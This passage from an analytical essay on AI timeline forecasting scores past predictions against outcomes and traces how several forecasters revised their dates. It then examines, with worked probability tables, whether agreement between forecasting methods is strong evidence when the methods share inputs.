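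Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading "six months" from a company leader as six to 18 months.

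Some of the forecasts are his own, which he made in August 2025 as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
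| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his FrontierMath forecast was still 62 points too low. A gap in points can mislead, because test scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Todd had also forecast 97% for 2030. If his expected scores followed the usual S-shaped curve between his two forecasts, he expected AI to take more than four and a half years to reach 94%, until about spring 2030, but it took 13 months.

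He blames two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Of his five formal forecasts, three landed inside his stated range and two were much too low. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

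Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after he knew the outcomes, and his 18 months fall in a period when AI was speeding up, so anyone who extended the older trend would have predicted too little progress. His two big misses are also related, since both concern problems with checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning especially well. Forecasters look better in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking.

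The organisers of the 2022 tournament fixed its questions in advance, which avoids the problem of choosing them after the results are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Three questions asked how well language models would do by June 2025 on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). According to an online summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), experts gave the results that occurred probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the three results were independent, their combined chance would have been about 2% on the experts' forecasts. But a better language model usually improves on all three tests, so the combined chance could have been nearly as high as 21%. The experts did underestimate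 progress, but by a fairly ordinary amount.

### A forecast that ran early

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, as progress on most measures has been slower than it predicted in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that by the end of 2025 progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if the individual predictions are averaged. With more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario sets in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

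Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, and in places it was too cautious. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind the scenario on one measure and ahead on another because the scenario linked the two, and that link may have been wrong even where the separate predictions were close.

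The economy has changed much less than AI benchmark scores have. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. So far they have been right about GDP and employment. A forecast of slow adoption and very fast benchmark progress would have been the most accurate, and it is compatible with almost any view about when transformative AI will arrive.

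The error in one forecast can be a poor guide to the error in another. AI researchers' forecast for when AI would solve famous open mathematics problems was about 28 years too late. If we moved their forecast for machines that beat people at every task 28 years earlier, it would change from 2047 to 2019, when no such machines existed.

### How Kokotajlo and Cotra changed their dates

A forecaster's revisions show what kind of evidence changes their mind. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives reasons for some of Kokotajlo's revisions, and his group's later updates explain the revisions he has made since.

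| Date | Kokotajlo's forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI around 2070 | Lifland's inference from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | Around 2050 | Kokotajlo raised that 30% to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030, for the point of no return | Probably his reworking of Cotra's spreadsheet |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Not recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Not recorded, though he had recently joined OpenAI |
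| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gap between passing benchmarks and doing the job |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 2030, then December 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower target |
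| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New estimates based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, instead of even odds before 2029 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April change mixed new measurements with a new judgement. AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its test and measured newer models. He also lowered the horizon that automated coding would require from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower target alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole change. (On an accelerating curve it would matter less.)

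The November change came from outside the group. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figure from METR's investigation. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of benchmarks, but since October 2025 the rate had been about 29 points a year.

Lifland has revised his AGI forecast for various reasons, and only some of the revisions reflect anything new that AI had done. In 2021 he put AGI around 2060, partly because he thought people in AI safety were selected for expecting it soon. He moved to 2050 in July 2022 after underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU. By mid-2024 he had moved to 2035, which he attributes partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. He reached 2031 in April 2025, then went back to 2033 that July after corrections to the group's model, and to 2035 by November.

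Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in August 2022, a change she attributed mostly to further thought and conversation rather than events. Her shorter-range forecasts have also been too slow. In January 2026 she predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours gave a little under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case growth was speeding up.

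Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her end-of-year forecast to more than 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range would mean almost no progress since the previous model. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person over eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. METR was also running short of long tasks, so her new forecast may be impossible to score.

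In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all of AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who generally expected AI sooner than she did, told her this seemed a bit high. She came to agree, but by the time she wrote the later post she thought 10% was about right again.

In November, Mowshowitz complained that many people revising their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving. Kokotajlo's record offers some support for this. If a forecaster takes in news promptly, the direction of one revision shouldn't do much to predict the next. The ten changes in the table switch direction only twice. If each direction were a coin toss, there would be two or fewer switches about 9% of the time. Ten changes are too few to prove that he reacts slowly,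 especially since the later ones concern different milestones. But after he moved to an earlier date in April and again in August, readers had some reason to expect the next move to be earlier too.

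## Does agreement between forecasting methods answer the critics?

A critic who finds a doubtful assumption in one forecast hasn't shown that the others share it. Surveys of researchers, prediction markets, compute models and extrapolated trends all leave some chance of transformative AI within ten years. Defenders of short timelines can therefore reply that no single hidden assumption could explain this agreement. This is their most general answer, because it doesn't require them to defend any particular model.

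In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues present evidence that different forecasting methods have shifted toward earlier dates. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. The estimate from the main survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Compute models that once gave 2040 or later now give about 2030 when updated with recent data (though Crox got that date partly by lowering the compute requirement). Sarma and colleagues say that a shift this consistent across independent methods "strengthens the signal". In a later chapter, they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

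### How far the methods agree

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky compared several approaches to forecasting transformative AI. A survey of AI researchers implied about a 20% chance by 2036, the biological anchors model gave more than 10%, and Davidson's priors gave 8%. Karnofsky disclosed that his organisation, Open Philanthropy, had produced many of the reports he relied on. He also agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but he didn't think people should wait for a mature field before acting.

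A 2023 review by Epoch AI shows less agreement. It covers five explicit models and five forecasts that people made by overall judgement. Only one of the models, Cotra's, reached a 10% chance by 2031. The other four reached it between 2042 and 2060, although one concerned copying a human brain in software rather than transformative AI. All five judgement-based forecasts reached 10% by 2029.

When the review came out, only one of the five models and people's judgement gave a substantial probability of transformative AI in the coming decade. The reviewers took the gap between people's judgement and most of the models as a sign that people were using information or reasoning that none of the models contained. They may have been right, since AI then progressed faster than most forecasters expected. But the other four models didn't confirm people's near-term forecasts.

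Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the argument more modestly, to show only that short timelines are plausible. Its best supporting example is the 80% chance that Metaculus users gave to AI passing a demanding Turing test by 2029. The paper is concerned with a different milestone, AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, though passing the test might be good evidence that AI has reached it.

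### What the methods share

The same DeepMind paper identifies two facts that have inspired many forecasts: the long fall in the price of computation and rough limits on how much computation a brain performs. In 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good combined a similar hardware trend with the size of the brain and predicted an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years. Moravec and Cotra later made more careful forecasts of the same kind. If brains are a poor guide to what machines need, as Yudkowsky argues, these forecasts all share that fault.

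Davidson's 2023 model takes its training requirement from Cotra's. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, another compute model, gave a median date of 2036 with its default inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, it resembles Cotra's model except that it estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. It is therefore a useful check on Cotra's brain comparison, but not on the assumption that compute determines the date. *Timelines to Transformative AI* finds that many timeline predictions depend on the scaling hypothesis, roughly the idea that enlarging current methods will keep making AI more capable.

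People also use results from one method in another. Epoch AI's review lists Cotra's personal forecast separately from her model, but she derived the forecast from the model. Karnofsky's forecast, also on the list, draws on several of the models. Metaculus users can read all of these models and forecasts.

Investment has a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues rate growth in compute and in capital spending as two highly robust signals, but compute grows largely because companies spend money on it. They also note that the companies spending the most often make the boldest predictions, so their spending can't independently confirm those predictions.

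Even the shift towards earlier dates has a common cause, since survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all saw ChatGPT and the models that followed it. If those systems were good evidence of faster progress, all three groups should have moved their forecasts earlier. But once one group had done so, the same change by the other two added little further evidence.

Forecasters who read one another's work don't always arrive at the same date. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* (not Karnofsky's essay of the same name), Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo and Cotra both used a compute-based approach, illustrated by Cotra's report and Davidson's model, yet her median was three times his. Ord shows the three forecasts together in Forethought's essay and says that one could do a lot worse than mixing them.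 An equal mixture would give the compute-based approach two-thirds of the weight. If compute turned out to matter less than Kokotajlo and Cotra thought, both their forecasts would be too early, though by different amounts.

Shared errors can also make forecasts too late, since most of the groups in Todd's comparison had expected too little progress. Critics therefore can't conclude that the forecast dates are too early just because the methods depend on one another.

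### Counting the independent forecasts

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The formula that discounts forecasters who think alike, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), also applies to forecasting methods, where n is the number of methods and r is the average correlation between their errors. Five methods with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more methods hardly helps, because the total cannot exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here.

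How much a reader should update on agreement between methods depends heavily on whether the methods are independent. Suppose a reader gives early arrival a 20% chance, and each method's result is twice as likely if arrival is early as if it is late. One such result raises the 20% to 33%. Five independent results would raise it to 89%, but five that count as only 1.5 independent ones would raise it to just 41%, if their errors follow a bell curve.

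Nobody has measured r for timeline methods, so 0.6 is only an illustration, but other kinds of forecasting give some idea of the range. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, which would make five forecasts count as between 2.3 and 3.6 independent ones. Spiro also found an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, so those three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Sarma and colleagues used models from the same three companies to draft most of their review, and say they stayed alert to blind spots the models might share.) Timeline methods probably have a higher correlation than ordinary human forecasts, because they share inputs as well as evidence.

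Discussion can increase agreement between forecasts without making them more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 language models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, such as very large counts. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because the copies tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same question. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. People aren't copies of one another, but *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) describes a milder version of this effect, in which group members who can see each other's predictions make more similar predictions and the group can do worse.

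The methods least related to Cotra's model support the proponents' reply best. Most of the thousands of researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed work outside the group that built the compute models. Their answers imply a chance of 10% or about 30% by 2037, depending on the question's wording. Davidson's count of calendar years, which doesn't use compute, gives 4% by 2036. Both methods support a chance well above zero, but they don't agree on how large it is.

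### Changing several choices together

Agreement between methods would mean more if the probability of early arrival did not fall much when all the contested choices were changed at once. The earlier example gave a 24% chance of arrival within ten years. It spread belief evenly over requirements from 10^29 to 10^50 FLOP and assumed that growth slows after four years.

A sceptic might start by giving equal weight to the compute forecast and a prior over calendar years, which put only 3% on the decade. The average is about 13%. If the sceptic then allows a 30% chance that a shortage of something other than compute, such as data or a good enough learning method, prevents arrival, the probability falls to about 10%. This adjustment applies only to the compute half of the forecast, since the calendar-year prior already reflects how long ambitious projects took with all their obstacles. If the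 sceptic also asks for a stricter milestone that comes five years after the first, the first has to arrive within five years instead of ten, and the probability falls to about 8%.

An enthusiast can make equally serious changes in the other direction. A ceiling of 10^50 is a billion times the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimated for the whole of evolution. Lowering the ceiling to 10^42 leaves 13 orders of magnitude instead of 21 and raises the original 24% to 38%. (Reserving 10% for still larger requirements, as Cotra did, makes it 35%.) If growth also continues at its recent pace for the full ten years, the chance rises to 79%.

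The table combines the two sets of changes. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Sceptic's changes | Ceiling 10^50, growth slows | Ceiling 10^50, growth stays fast | Ceiling 10^42, growth slows | Ceiling 10^42, growth stays fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 49% | 38% | 79% |
| Half the weight on calendar years | 13% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
| 30% chance that another shortage prevents arrival | 10% | 18% | 15% | 29% |
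| Milestone that comes five years later | 8% | 9% | 12% | 15% |

If compute gets at least half the weight, the probability of transformative AI within ten years is neither negligible nor close to 100% in every case in the table. It is above 50% in only one of the sixteen cases, and no exact figure, including the initial 24%, holds across all of them.

The lower limit depends on the weight given to compute. Somebody who gave it none would return to 3%, or about 1% for the stricter milestone, but would have to explain why AI has improved so much as developers used more compute, and why that improvement isn't evidence about the date. The table also leaves out all evidence about what current AI can do. A reader who accepts METR's findings about Anthropic, for instance, has a reason to raise the estimates in every column.

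### Choices that depend on one another

The table applies the same 30% chance of another shortage whether growth stays fast or slows, but the two are connected. Investors will keep paying for rapid growth only if AI keeps improving, which would make a crippling shortage of data or ideas less likely. Suppose the chance of such a shortage is 10% if growth stays fast and 50% if it slows. With the higher ceiling, the third row then becomes 7% for slow growth and 23% for fast growth, instead of 10% and 18%. The average barely changes, but the gap nearly doubles.

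Other choices are connected in similar ways. If transformative AI needs less compute than expected, companies will probably see better results and spend more. An AI that could do most research might also shorten the five years between the two milestones. Varying each choice separately misses these connections and makes both very early and very late arrival look less likely than they are.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) show how strongly the result can depend on a chain of separate steps. They estimated the probability that AI would be doing nearly all valuable human work by 2043, at human cost or less, by multiplying the probabilities of ten things they thought had to happen. For example, they gave 60% to inventing the necessary algorithms, 16% to running the AI for under $25 an hour, and 70% to avoiding derailment by war. The product was 0.4%.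 They admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds".

They also name the two mistakes that would make such a number meaningless: overlooking other routes to the same result, and using each step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that the earlier steps have succeeded. They believe they avoided both, and they did adjust for some connections between steps. In a world on track for transformative AI, they expected companies to build chip factories much faster than they do today, but they also expected a greater risk of war and strict regulation. Connections between steps can therefore make an early date more or less likely.

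A forecaster can deal with this by describing and weighting a few complete futures instead of adjusting one setting at a time. In the example above, a future with continued fast growth and few shortages gives 23%, and one with a slowdown and frequent shortages gives 7%. Someone who thinks the first is three times as likely as the second gets 19%, and someone who reverses those weights gets 11%. Forecasters can then watch for evidence that favors one future over the other, such as whether companies keep raising their spending on compute and whether larger training runs keep producing better models.
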